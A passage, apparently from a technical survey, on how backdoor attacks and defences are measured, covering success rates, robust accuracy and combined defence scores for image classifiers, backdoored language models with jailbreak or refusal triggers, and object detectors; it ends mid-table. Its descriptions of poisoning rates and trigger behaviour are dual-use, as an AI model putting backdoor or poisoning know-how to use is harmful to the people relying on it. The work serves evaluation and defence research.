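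Adding targets lowers the ASR much more when few training images are poisoned. At a poison rate of 0.2%, or 100 of the 50,000 training images, the ASR was 87.8% with one target, 50.7% with five and 43.8% with ten. With ten targets, the network had only about ten poisoned examples of each label change.

The ASR also depends on how classes are grouped and which target each group gets. Wang and colleagues grouped similar classes together and gave each group a target that looks very different. For two targets, one of their mappings sends cats, dogs and frogs to "truck" and the other seven classes to "dog". A triggered cat image that the network mistakes for a dog is still classified as "truck", so the grouping raises the ceiling on the ASR and also makes the backdoor easier to learn. With ten targets on CIFAR-100, their mappings gave an ASR that was on average 25.8 points higher than with random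 mappings, over a range of poison rates. Two ASRs reported for "ten targets" can therefore come from very different tasks.

A random mapping can also send a class to itself. If the attacker draws each group's target at random from the full list of classes, this happens to one class on average, regardless of the number of groups. Such a class must be excluded from the attack success rate because its target is the correct label.

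### Averages over inputs, classes and triggers

An attack with several source classes or several triggers has several success rates, and there is more than one way to combine them. Imagine a backdoor that turns stop signs and speed-limit signs into warning signs, with either a square or a flower as the trigger. A researcher tests it on these signs:

| Trigger | Stop signs | Speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|
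| Square | 810 of 900 (90%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Flower | 30 of 100 (30%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |

Over all 1,200 tests, the ASR is 78.3%. By class, it is 84% for stop signs and 50% for speed-limit signs, an average of 67%. By trigger, it is 89% for the square and 25% for the flower, an average of 57%. The overall ASR is higher than both averages mainly because the researcher tested the square five times as often as the flower.

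In Gu and colleagues' random-target results, the clean model's accuracy of 82.0% on signs with stickers is again weighted by class size. The plain mean of the three classes is 80.4%, which would make the baseline error 19.6% instead of 18.0%.

Averages over runs can mislead in the same way. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with eight targets, the ASR was 87.4% without a defense. After fine-pruning, it averaged 47.1% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 40.4 points. A spread that wide suggests that pruning removed the backdoor in some runs and left it almost intact in others, so few if any of the networks would have had an ASR near 47%.

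When a network has several triggers, it is best to report each success rate separately, as *NNoculation* (Veldanda, Liu and colleagues, 2021) does. One of its face-recognition networks had three triggers, each with its own target person. Lipstick worked on 91.5% of faces, an eyebrow highlighter on 91.4% and sunglasses on 100%. The mean is 94.3%, but it doesn't show how many faces were vulnerable to all three. If all three triggers were tested on the same faces, that share could be from 82.9% to 91.4%. The person whose faces must be excluded also changes with the trigger, but with 1,283 people in the dataset this hardly affects the rates.

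The mean ASR is least useful after a repair. Veldanda and colleagues applied fine-pruning to another network, in which the same three triggers all caused misclassification as one person. The ASR fell to 0% for lipstick and 2% for the eyebrow highlighter, but only to 68.3% for sunglasses. The mean of 23.4% understates the risk because an attacker can choose to wear the sunglasses.

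## Triggered inputs that miss the target, and scores that combine the metrics

If the "deer" attack fails on a triggered photograph of a cat, the network may have answered "cat", or it may have answered "frog". The ASR is the same either way. Robust accuracy separates the two outcomes by counting the triggered inputs that still get their true label. Wu and colleagues introduced it in the first version of *BackdoorBench*, in 2022. Over inputs from outside the target class, it is

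$$\mathrm{RA} = \Pr[f(T(x)) = y \mid y \neq t]$$

Each of these inputs gets the target label, its true label or some other wrong label. The target label and the true label differ, so no input counts toward both the ASR and the robust accuracy, and $\mathrm{ASR} + \mathrm{RA} \leq 1$. The gap between the sum and 1 is the share of inputs with some other wrong label. Suppose that after a repair, the CIFAR-10 network labels 180 of the 9,000 triggered images as deer and 7,200 correctly. The ASR is 2%, the robust accuracy is 80%, and the other 1,620 images make up a gap of 18%. On a two-class task the gap is always zero, so the robust accuracy is always $1 - \mathrm{ASR}$.

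### Stopping the attack without restoring the answer

When a backdoor's ASR is near 100%, almost no triggered inputs can receive other wrong labels. These labels appear mainly after a defence, because a network can learn not to classify triggered inputs as "deer" without learning the correct labels.

One repair method shows how this can happen. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, look for small changes to clean images that make the backdoored network and the network under repair give the same wrong answer $w$. They then retrain the second network with a penalty of

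$$-\log(1 - p_w)$$

where $p_w$ is the probability it gives to $w$. The penalty shrinks as probability moves away from $w$, wherever it goes. If $w$ is "deer" and the image shows a cat, moving the probability to "frog" helps as much as moving it to "cat". Another term in the training objective rewards accuracy on clean images, which should help the network find the right label, but the penalty itself doesn't require it.

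Liu and colleagues measured both rates for three defences on CIFAR-10. NAD fine-tunes the network under the guidance of a second network. ABL isolates suspicious training images and makes the network unlearn them. Their own method, NAB, plants a second, harmless backdoor that overrides the attacker's. These are averages over five attacks on a ResNet-18, and the last column follows by subtraction if both rates cover the same images:

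| Defence | Clean accuracy | ASR | Robust accuracy | Other wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 89.00% | 3.90% | 82.45% | 13.65% |
| ABL | 90.04% | 2.67% | 86.86% | 10.47% |
| NAB | 92.44% | 0.52% | 72.95% | 26.53% |

NAB has the highest clean accuracy and the lowest ASR, but it classifies the fewest triggered images correctly. Ordinary mistakes can't explain most of its errors on triggered images, since it misclassifies only 7.6% of clean ones. Liu and colleagues blame the labels that NAB guesses for suspicious training images, because those guesses are often wrong. An attacker who needs the answer "deer" would succeed against NAB about once in 190 tries, but one who only wants a mistake would succeed 27% of the time, about twice as often as against ABL.

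A defence can also reject inputs instead of labelling them. Liu and colleagues extended NAB to reject any input whose label changes when the defender adds the second backdoor's trigger, and this version rejected 94.4% of triggered images. Their "defense success rate" of 99.4% counts a triggered image as a success if the system either rejects it or labels it correctly, so it isn't comparable with robust accuracy. Only about 5% of triggered images passed the filter and were labelled correctly. Rejecting so many images may be acceptable for a face-recognition lock, which can stay shut, but not for a car that has to react to a stop sign.

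The filter rejected 3.4% of clean images. The system accepted and correctly labelled 91.7% of all clean images, only 0.7 points below its clean accuracy without the filter, because most of the rejected images would have been mislabelled anyway.

### More classes, larger gaps

Wu and colleagues plotted robust accuracy against ASR for 12 attacks and 16 defences on four datasets, using a PreAct-ResNet18 and a poison rate of 5%. A point's distance from the line where the two rates add to 100% shows the size of the gap. The overall distances grew with the number of classes:

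| Dataset | Classes | Clean model's error on ordinary images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 6.35% | Smallest |
| GTSRB | 43 | 1.89% | Second smallest |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 29.03% | Second largest |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 42.19% | Largest |

They attribute the gap to the number of labels, because a network with more labels has more trouble recovering the correct one. But much of the gap on the two hardest datasets must come from ordinary error. On Tiny ImageNet, even a clean model misclassifies 42% of ordinary images. If those errors were spread evenly across the 199 wrong labels, only about 0.2% of images would be classified as the target, so a perfect repair would still leave a gap of about 42 points.

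The best evidence for their explanation comes from GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs. The gap is larger there than on CIFAR-10, even though a clean model makes fewer errors on the traffic signs. But a comparison of two datasets is weak evidence, and these two differ in more than their number of classes.

Researchers can judge a repair by comparing the repaired model's robust accuracy with a clean model's accuracy on the same triggered images. A robust accuracy of 55% would be close to the best expected on Tiny ImageNet but very poor on GTSRB.

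### When the two rates add to more than 100%

The bound holds only if the count excludes target-class inputs. When the target class is deer, a triggered image of a deer has the same true label and target label, so the answer "deer" raises both the ASR and the robust accuracy.

Suppose the target class is deer, and a repaired CIFAR-10 network labels 95% of the triggered images in every class correctly but labels 50 of the 9,000 non-deer images as deer. Over all 10,000 images, the robust accuracy is 95%. The ASR is 10%, because it counts those 50 images and the 950 correctly labeled deer, so the two rates add to 105%. If the target class makes up a share $p$ of the test set, the sum can reach $1 + p$, which is 110% on CIFAR-10 and 150% on a balanced two-class task.

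A published sum above 100% therefore shows that target-class inputs were counted or that the two rates cover different images, but a lower sum doesn't show that target-class inputs were left out. *BDFirewall* (2025), which cleans each input before the network sees it, reports robust accuracy as "poisoned sample accuracy", averaged over all poisoned test samples, without specifying whether these include the target class. Yu and colleagues are more explicit about including it. Several defences cut their attack's ASR to around 10%, which they call the lowest level because 10% of the test samples already have the target label.

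### Two scores for a defence

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, combined ASR and clean accuracy into a single score, which *BackdoorBench* calls the defence effectiveness rate, or DER. With subscript 0 for the network before the defence and 1 for the network after it,

$$\mathrm{DER} = \frac{\max(0,\ \mathrm{ASR}_0 - \mathrm{ASR}_1) - \max(0,\ \mathrm{CA}_0 - \mathrm{CA}_1) + 1}{2}$$

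A defence that changes nothing has a DER of 0.5. One that cuts the ASR from 100% to 0% without reducing clean accuracy scores 1. If a defence cuts the ASR from 99% to 5% and clean accuracy from 93% to 90%, its DER is $(0.94 - 0.03 + 1)/2 = 0.955$.

Now suppose a defence ruins the network. The ASR falls from 100% to 0%, but clean accuracy falls from 93% to 10%, and robust accuracy rises only from 0% to 10%. The network now does about as well as one that answers "cat" to every input. The defence's DER is $(1 - 0.83 + 1)/2 = 0.585$, which is better than the score for leaving the backdoor alone. No defence that takes the ASR from 100% to 0% can score below 0.5, however much clean accuracy it loses.

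Wu and colleagues added a second score, the robust improvement rate, or RIR, which replaces the fall in ASR with the rise in robust accuracy:

$$\mathrm{RIR} = \frac{\max(0,\ \mathrm{RA}_1 - \mathrm{RA}_0) - \max(0,\ \mathrm{CA}_0 - \mathrm{CA}_1) + 1}{2}$$

The ruined network's RIR is $(0.10 - 0.83 + 1)/2 = 0.135$, far below the 0.5 for doing nothing. When the ASR falls and robust accuracy rises, subtracting one formula from the other gives

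$$\mathrm{DER} - \mathrm{RIR} = \frac{(1 - \mathrm{ASR}_1 - \mathrm{RA}_1) - (1 - \mathrm{ASR}_0 - \mathrm{RA}_0)}{2}$$

which is half the growth in the share of triggered inputs with some other wrong label. For the ruined network, that share grew from 0% to 90%, and the scores differ by 0.45.

The choice of score changes which of Liu and colleagues' three defences ranks first. Before any defence, their networks had an average clean accuracy of 94.02% and an ASR of 99.45%, so robust accuracy was close to zero. NAB has the highest DER, at 0.987, followed by ABL at 0.964 and NAD at 0.953. But ABL has the highest RIR, at 0.914, followed by NAD at 0.887 and NAB at about 0.857.

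RIR is the same whether the network gives the triggered images it still misclassifies the attacker's label or random labels. A defence that left an ASR of 27% could therefore have the same RIR as NAB.

### What a single score is worth

A combined score lets readers survey many results at once. Wu and colleagues plotted DER as a heat map for 192 pairs of attack and defence in each setting. The map shows that the attack that blends a pattern into the whole image resists most defences, unlike the *BadNets* patch, and that most defences do worse on Tiny ImageNet than on the other datasets.

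A very high DER also means that both the remaining ASR and the lost clean accuracy are small, because their sum can be at most $2(1 - \mathrm{DER})$. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) reports a DER of 98.06% on Tiny ImageNet, which limits the sum to 3.9 points. (The paper prints the formula with accuracy and ASR exchanged, presumably by mistake, since that version can give negative scores.) At a DER of 80%, the limit is 40 points, and readers can't tell from the score whether the defence left the backdoor in place or damaged the network.

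Zhu and colleagues' results include damage of this kind. On Tiny ImageNet, a pruning defence called ANP removed a warping backdoor completely but cut clean accuracy from 57.81% to 30.34%, and its DER was still 84.51%. On CIFAR-10, ABL removed another backdoor but cut clean accuracy from 84.49% to 48.06%, with a DER of 80.72%.

The cause is that DER sets the price of one point of ASR at one point of clean accuracy. Four of their results for a single attack on CIFAR-10 show how much depends on that price. Besides ABL and plain fine-tuning, they include i-BAU, which searches for possible triggers and trains the network to ignore them, and FT-SAM, Zhu and colleagues' own form of fine-tuning:

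| Defence | Clean accuracy | ASR | DER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.47% | 99.99% | – |
| Fine-tuning | 92.59% | 35.50% | 81.80% |
| ABL | 70.70% | 0.02% | 88.60% |
| i-BAU | 89.29% | 0.54% | 97.63% |
| FT-SAM | 92.75% | 4.12% | 97.57% |

ABL has a higher DER than fine-tuning, although it lowers clean accuracy by almost 23 points. The order would flip if a point of ASR counted for less than 0.62 points of clean accuracy. For i-BAU and FT-SAM, the order flips at 0.97, so i-BAU's lead depends almost entirely on weighting the two metrics equally.

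Wei and colleagues write the defender's aim as minimising the error rate on clean inputs plus $\lambda$ times the ASR, and they leave the value of $\lambda$ open. DER amounts to setting $\lambda = 1$ whenever the defence lowers both metrics, but nothing about the task makes 1 the natural value. If one input in a thousand carried the trigger, equal weights would be right only if a successful attack did 999 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. That ratio may be too low for a lock on a bank vault and is surely too high for an app that sorts holiday photographs.

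DER also depends on the strength of the attack, because a defence can't reduce ASR by more than its starting value. An all-to-all attack on Tiny ImageNet started at only 27.81% ASR, which capped the DER at 63.9%. FT-SAM cut the ASR to 2.09%, lowered clean accuracy by 3.75 points, and scored 60.99%. That is lower than the 84.51% ANP scored against a different attack, even though ANP wrecked the network. DERs are therefore best compared for the same attack.

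*Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (A, Samavedam and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a score based on relative changes:

$$\Gamma = \frac{1}{2}\left[1 - \max\left(0,\ \frac{\mathrm{CA}_0 - \mathrm{CA}_1}{\mathrm{CA}_0}\right) + \max\left(0,\ \frac{\mathrm{ASR}_0 - \mathrm{ASR}_1}{\mathrm{ASR}_0}\right)\right]$$

By this formula, FT-SAM's result on the weak attack scores 0.93 and ANP's scores 0.76, which is a much more sensible order. But the ruined network from the worked example still scores 0.55, and a defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. Any defence that reduces the ASR to zero scores at least 0.5.

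The maximum terms in DER treat any increase in clean accuracy or ASR as no change. Zhu and colleagues included them because a defence rarely raises either. Yet in their CIFAR-10 results, most of the defences raised clean accuracy against two of the ten attacks, often by about six points, and this did not improve their scores. On Tiny ImageNet, one defence raised the ASR of the warping attack from 96.50% to 99.68%, which did not lower its score.

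### Plots and accuracy budgets

A scatter plot of clean accuracy against ASR shows both metrics without having to decide how much weight each should get. In Wu and colleagues' version, ASR is on the horizontal axis and each mark is one attack paired with one defence, so the defender wants marks near the top left corner. Most marks are about as high as those for the undefended networks, so most of the defences reduced the ASR without lowering clean accuracy much.

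If one defence's mark is both higher and further left than another's, that defence is better however ASR and clean accuracy are weighted. FT-SAM beats plain fine-tuning this way in the table above. The weighting matters only when neither defence beats the other on both metrics, as with i-BAU and FT-SAM. All marks with the same DER lie on a line rising at 45 degrees when the axes have the same scale and the defences face the same backdoored network. A reader who thinks ASR matters more can imagine a steeper line. The drawback of the plot is that 192 marks are hard to tell apart.

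Some researchers instead limit how much a defence may lower clean accuracy, which rules out ruined networks, and then compare only ASRs. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) stops any defence that lowers clean accuracy by more than 2%. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) sets the limit at 5%, on the grounds that excessive pruning removes the backdoor but makes the model unusable.

The size of the limit can still determine which defence ranks first. In the table above, a limit of 2 points would exclude i-BAU, which loses 4.18 points of clean accuracy, and FT-SAM would rank first with an ASR of 4.12%. With a limit of 5 points, i-BAU would rank first with 0.54%. A limit also restricts how aggressive a defence can be. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* had to lower the pruning rate used in earlier work to 0.1% to stay within its 2% limit. A high ASR after such a test shows that the backdoor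 survives repairs that sacrifice little clean accuracy, but a repair that sacrifices more might still remove it.

### How an attack trades accuracy for success

Attackers also face a trade-off between ASR and clean accuracy. Pang and colleagues object that the way papers usually report ASR and clean accuracy drop doesn't describe it. A single pair of numbers is one point on the trade-off curve. An attack with an ASR of 90% and a drop of 0.2 points might reach 99% with a further drop of 0.1 points, or it might need a further drop of 3 points.

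They traced the curve by varying the share of triggered inputs in the training data while keeping the drop in clean accuracy within 3%. They then rescaled each attack's ASR and accuracy drop to run from 0 to 1. Every attack gained disproportionately in ASR for a small loss of clean accuracy.

Pang and colleagues summarise each curve by the area under it. In the 2020 version of their paper, the areas range from 0.837 to 0.966, and IMC, an attack that adjusts the trigger and the network together, has the largest. In the text, however, they describe IMC's area as the smallest and treat a small area as a sign of a favourable trade-off. With ASR on the vertical axis, a favourable trade-off should give a large area. The reported areas therefore fit their conclusion that IMC does best, and the wording is probably reversed.

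The rescaling also removes information that an attacker would want. An attack whose ASR climbs from 40% to 50% can have the same area as one that climbs from 40% to 100%. The unscaled curve would show the difference.

Pang and colleagues also measure how confident the network is when an attack succeeds. Their "trojan misclassification confidence" is the average probability that the network gives the target label, calculated only over the triggered inputs it classifies as that label. They consider an attack stronger than another with the same ASR if this confidence is higher.

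On a ten-class version of ImageNet, an attack that adds a trigger-detecting module to the network had an ASR of 100% but an average confidence of only 0.50. Another, which makes triggered images resemble the target class inside the network, had an ASR of 97.4% and an average confidence of 0.99. The ranking reverses if a success must have a confidence of at least 0.85, the threshold in Chen and colleagues' face-recognition experiments. The averages imply that the first attack's ASR would then be at most 59% and the second's at least about 91%.

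Average confidence can't replace the ASR because it leaves out failed attacks. An attack that disguises its trigger as a reflection had an average confidence of 1.0 on CIFAR-10 but an ASR of only 52.1%. Rescaling a network's raw scores changes its probabilities without changing its predicted labels, so a difference in confidence matters mainly for systems that compare confidence with a threshold.

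## Text generators and object detectors: what replaces the label and the accuracy

A classifier outputs a single label, so a program can score it by checking whether that label matches the expected one. A language model can do what the attacker wants in many different wordings, and an object detector returns a list of boxes for each image. Both need a new rule for what counts as a successful attack and a new measure of how well the model performs on clean inputs.

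Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, keep the classifier's formulas for language models, so an output counts only if it equals the attacker's output or, for clean accuracy, the correct answer. This works for two of their three datasets, where the model names the topic of a news article or the sentiment of a review. The third tests safety, and there the "target" is a kind of behaviour. Two answers that both comply with a request will almost never match word for word, so the equals sign has to stand for a judgement:

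$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(x_i, f(T(x_i))\big)$$

Here $J$ is 1 if the chosen rule counts the output as a success and 0 if it doesn't.

In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) specify how to score jailbreaking backdoors, where the trigger is meant to make a model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. They count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, and define clean accuracy as the share of untriggered harmful requests that the model refuses.

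### Deciding whether an output counts

The strictest rule is an exact match. It suits an attacker who wants one fixed message, but it can fail an attack for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark of attacks on language models, scored one attack on mathematical reasoning in two ways. The attacker wants the model to solve a problem and then multiply the answer by 2.1. One rate counts outputs that include the extra step, and the other counts only those that end in exactly the attacker's number. These are the results on a set of school mathematics problems, with the product of the first two columns added:

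| Model | Accuracy without the attack | Includes the extra step | Product | Exact target answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.2% | 82.5% | 17.5% | 8.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 34.0% | 81.1% | 27.6% | 15.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.0% | 94.7% | 47.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.9% | 96.4% | 50.0% | 44.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.5% | 99.2% | 87.8% | 84.4% |

The smallest model has an ASR of 82.5% or 8.6%, depending on the rule. A model must solve the problem before it can produce the exact target, so its ordinary ability limits the exact-match rate, much as it does in an all-to-all attack. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable. Both rates support this, but the exact-match rate rises almost tenfold from the smallest model to the largest, and much of that rise must come from larger models being better at mathematics.

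Keyword rules are looser. The usual rule searches for refusal phrases and counts any output that contains none as a success. It takes little compute and is easy to reproduce, but it doesn't check whether the answer is useful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model asked for fake news writes an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that it is false. The rule counts this as a successful attack because the model didn't refuse.

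*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) describes a harm score that rises with each word in the output that appears on a list of harmful words. A refusal that calls the request "harmful and illegal" can score 30, while a dangerous answer that avoids the listed words scores 0. A successful attack can therefore lower the score by eliminating refusals that contained those words.

Researchers can instead use a classifier trained to recognise harmful text, or ask a second language model to act as judge. Wan and colleagues compared eight such rules on the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models. The attack added adversarial text to the prompts and involved no backdoor, but the problem of scoring the output is the same. One of the researchers also labelled every response by hand and found 48 successes. Here are the refusal-phrase rule and three classifiers, with the last two columns calculated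 from the misses and false alarms:

| Rule | Successes missed | False alarms | Responses counted | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | – | – | 48 | 4.6% |
| No refusal phrase | 7 | 27 | 68 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 65 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 33 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 58 | 5.6% |

OpenAI Moderation comes closest to the human rate because its misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out. Only 13 of the 58 responses it counted as successes were successes by the human labels. It scores the response without the request, has no category for misinformation, and often flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. The HarmBench classifier also missed many answers to requests for misinformation. As a result, the two classifiers rank the safety of Llama 2 and Llama 3 in opposite order. The ASRs for Llama 2 and Llama 3 are 4.4% and 1.9% with the HarmBench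 classifier, but 3.5% and 7.7% with OpenAI Moderation. They differ little by the human labels, at 4.2% and 5.0%.

The rule that agreed most closely with the human labels was to give a judge model, GPT-4o, written criteria and ask it for a yes or no. Its agreement was 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Asking a judge for a score instead also requires choosing a cutoff. With one set of scores from 1 to 5, the ASR was 4.6% when every score of at least 3 counted as a success, and 1.3% when only 5s did. The human labels are one person's judgement, so they are a reference point and may contain errors.

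Judge models also make obvious mistakes. *INSEP* (2026) compared a judge with a keyword matcher on 500 harmful prompts. The two agreed on 88% of one system's responses and 65% of another's. A manual check found that the judge was wrong in 37 of the roughly 60 disagreements on the first system, including one over a reply that gave steps for stealing a neighbour's Christmas decorations. On the second system, the keyword matcher missed replies that evaded the request without refusing it. A researcher has to read some of the outputs to know which method to trust.

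If the rule's error rates are known, their effect is easy to work out. Suppose a rule misses a share $m$ of real successes and wrongly counts a share $a$ of failures. If the true success rate is $q_1$ with the trigger and $q_0$ without it, the difference between the two measured rates is

$$(1 - m - a)(q_1 - q_0)$$

For the refusal-phrase rule in the table, $m$ is 7/48 and $a$ is 27/992, so the measured difference would be 83% of the true one. If a trigger had no effect, the measured difference would still be zero. This is a good reason to measure both rates, but the cancellation works only if the rule errs equally often on outputs with and without the trigger.

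### Measuring with and without the trigger

A more basic reason to measure both is that many language models show the behaviour the attacker wants without any trigger, so they have a high ASR but no working backdoor.

Li and colleagues report both rates for five data-poisoning attacks on four models, along with the rates for the original models. In the refusal task, the trigger is meant to make the model refuse ordinary instructions. In the jailbreaking task, it is meant to make the model comply with harmful ones. "VPI" and "BadNets" are two of the five attacks:

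| Model and task | Version | Without trigger | With trigger | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat, refusal | Original | 0.30% | 0.21% | −0.09 points |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, refusal | VPI | 0.50% | 98.99% | 98.49 points |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, jailbreaking | Original | 21.05% | 26.32% | 5.27 points |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, jailbreaking | BadNets | 35.40% | 87.88% | 52.48 points |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, jailbreaking | Original | 84.47% | 83.21% | −1.26 points |
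| Mistral 7B Instruct, jailbreaking | BadNets | 57.92% | 89.80% | 31.88 points |

The VPI attack on the refusal task produces a very clear backdoor. The backdoored model refuses about one ordinary instruction in 200 without the trigger and almost all of them with it, while the trigger has no effect on the original model.

ASR alone can be misleading. The original Mistral model has no backdoor, but its ASR for jailbreaking is 83.21%, higher than the 81.82% of a Llama 2 7B Chat model backdoored with VPI. Only the rate without the trigger, 84.47%, shows that Mistral complies with most harmful requests anyway. The benchmark includes a more extreme example, an attack that alters a model's internal activations to produce biased text. On Llama 3 8B, its ASR was 99.66%, and the rate without the trigger was 99.55%.

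The rate without the trigger is a different control from the baseline rate, which comes from running a clean model on triggered inputs. Zeng and colleagues combine the two in a two-by-two design, testing a clean and a poisoned model on both clean and triggered inputs. They apply it to how strongly the model favours the target label over the true one, but it also works for success rates. Subtracting the trigger's effect on the clean model from its effect on the poisoned model leaves the part that depends on both the poison and the trigger. For *BadNets* on Mistral, that is $31.88 - (-1.26) = 33.14$ points.

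Most of those 33 points come from a drop in Mistral's rate without the trigger. Poisoning lowered that rate by 26.55 points, but raised the rate with the trigger by only 6.59 points, from 83.21% to 89.80%. The training data paired harmful requests that lacked the trigger with refusals, so the attack mostly taught the model to refuse when the trigger was absent. The trigger does control this model's behaviour, but the attacker gained little from it, and the poisoned model is safer than the original for everyone else.

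On Llama 2, the same attack made the model comply with more harmful requests even without the trigger, raising the compliance rate from 21.05% to 35.40%. The original model's 5.27-point difference may be a single request, because its two rates equal 4/19 and 5/19. Neither rate is possible with the 120 test requests the paper describes.

Makhlouf and colleagues don't report a rate without the trigger, but because their clean accuracy counts refusals, it is 100% minus that figure:

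| Model | ASR | Refusals without trigger | Success without trigger | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 95.2% | 78.9% | 21.1% | 74.1 points |
| Llama 2 7B | 89.5% | 84.2% | 15.8% | 73.7 points |
| Mistral 7B | 89.1% | 78.9% | 21.1% | 68.0 points |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 85.7% | 98.7% | 1.3% | 84.4 points |

The paper describes the attack as most effective on GPT-2, which has the highest ASR. TinyLlama has the lowest ASR but by far the largest difference, so its behaviour depends most on the trigger.

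### What stands in for clean accuracy

Refusing harmful requests is a narrow test of normal behaviour. A useless model that refused every request would have a clean accuracy of 100% under Makhlouf and colleagues' rule. Their figures therefore can't support their broader claim that the Llama models preserve "utility" better. Supporting that claim would require testing harmless requests as well, as the refusal task in *BackdoorLLM* does.

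A benchmark score is the closest equivalent of clean accuracy. *Double Backdoored* (2024), which studies models that write code, measures the share of programming problems that a model solves on its first attempt, and reports no significant drop after the attack. But programming problems test only a small part of what a general-purpose model does. They would probably not have revealed that the Llama 2 model above became more willing to answer harmful requests when the trigger was absent. It makes sense to choose at least one benchmark close to the behaviour that the attack targets and others far from it.

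*ELBA-Bench* (2025) criticises earlier benchmarks of backdoors in language models for concentrating on ASR and overlooking performance on clean samples.

Li and colleagues use perplexity to check whether defences harm the model. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text of $N$ tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log p(w_k \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{k-1})\right)$$

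Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that always spread its probability evenly over eight possible next tokens would have a perplexity of 8.

In their refusal experiments on Llama 2 7B Chat, perplexity did reflect the damage from pruning, rising from an average of 7.66 to 11.93. But it is almost useless for measuring the backdoor. The five attacked models had perplexities between 7.59 and 7.72, while their ASRs ranged from 54.91% to 98.99%.

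Perplexity can also stay the same when the output gets worse. One of the defences changes only the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks unlikely words. At a temperature of 3.0, the average ASR on the refusal task fell from 84.09% to 18.05%, and the perplexity of each of the five models stayed the same to two decimal places. Such a high temperature usually makes text incoherent, so the defence may have stopped the fixed refusal message by making all the output incoherent. Perplexity calculated from the model's original probabilities would not change, because the defence does not change the weights. Scoring the answers to ordinary questions would show whether they had become incoherent too.

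A figure labelled "clean accuracy" may also come from the wrong inputs. For the attack on reasoning, *BackdoorLLM* reports that Llama 3 70B's accuracy on the school mathematics problems fell from 88.5% to 0.9%. Such a drop on clean inputs would make the attack impossible to hide, but the reported accuracy almost certainly covers triggered questions. On a set of yes-or-no questions, where the attacker wants the opposite of the correct answer, accuracy and the exact-match ASR add up to between 99.6% and 100% for all five models. Accuracy on triggered questions (robust accuracy) and ASR must add up this way when there are only two answers, but accuracy on untriggered questions would have no reason to. The clean accuracy of the attacked models therefore remains unknown.

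### Object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a class and a confidence. The usual score on clean images is mean average precision, or mAP. A box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps the true box enough. The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. For each class, researchers lower the minimum confidence for reporting a box and plot precision, the share of reported boxes that are correct, against recall, the share of real objects found. Average precision is the area under that curve, and mAP is its mean over all classes. "mAP50" requires an overlap of at least 50%, while "mAP50:95" averages the results for overlap thresholds from 50% to 95%.

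Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *CIS-BA*, tested a backdoor whose trigger is a person holding an umbrella overhead. In one version, the detector is meant to label the person as a stop sign, and in the other, it is meant to miss the person. Each has its own success rate:

- For misclassification, the ASR is the share of video frames with the trigger in which the detector misclassifies the person.
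- For disappearance, it is the share of those frames in which the detector doesn't find the person.
- The false trigger rate is the share of frames without a valid trigger, such as those with the umbrella in the wrong position, that set off the attack anyway.

They measured mAP on the COCO collection of photographs and the other rates on videos they filmed themselves:

| Measure | YOLOv3, misclassified | YOLOv3, vanished | YOLOv8, misclassified | YOLOv8, vanished |
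|---|---|---|---|---|
| mAP50, clean model | 68.86% | 68.86% | 67.74% | 67.74% |
| mAP50, backdoored model | 67.96% | 68.62% | 67.56% | 67.83% |
| ASR, varied light, distance and angle | 99.67% | 99.66% | 99.18% | 98.80% |
| ASR, varied umbrella positions | 97.96% | 95.38% | 96.56% | 95.94% |
| False trigger rate | 1.13% | 0.47% | 3.92% | 1.62% |

The largest drop in mAP50 is 0.90 points. Like clean accuracy, mAP is an average over classes. COCO has 80 classes, so a 40-point drop in average precision on people alone would lower mAP by only half a point.

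The umbrella trigger also makes it hard to define a clean image, because about 1.5% of the COCO training images contain the trigger naturally. If the 5,000 validation images contain it at the same rate and the researchers left them all in, about 75 of them would set off the backdoor and count as errors. The attack's success on those images could then account for part of the drop in mAP.

The false trigger rate takes the place of the rate without the trigger, but averaging it can hide large differences between videos. YOLOv8's 3.92% for misclassification is the mean of 0.78%, 0% and 10.99% from three videos. The false triggers in the third video occurred mostly when the umbrella was close to a valid position. They amount to about 90 frames, or 1.5 seconds at 60 frames per second. Since neighbouring frames look almost the same, these may be only a few separate mistakes.

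### When one object gets two labels

A classifier that answers "deer" can't also answer "cat", but a detector can draw two boxes around one object and give them different classes. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, found that the usual ASR for misclassification ignores this. It counts a success when the detector reports the attacker's class, even if it reports the true class too. They therefore add a true detection rate, the share of triggered objects that the detector still finds under their real class. These are their results on COCO for an earlier attack, BadDet, and their own:

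| Detector | BadDet, ASR | BadDet, true detection rate | BadDet+, ASR | BadDet+, true detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
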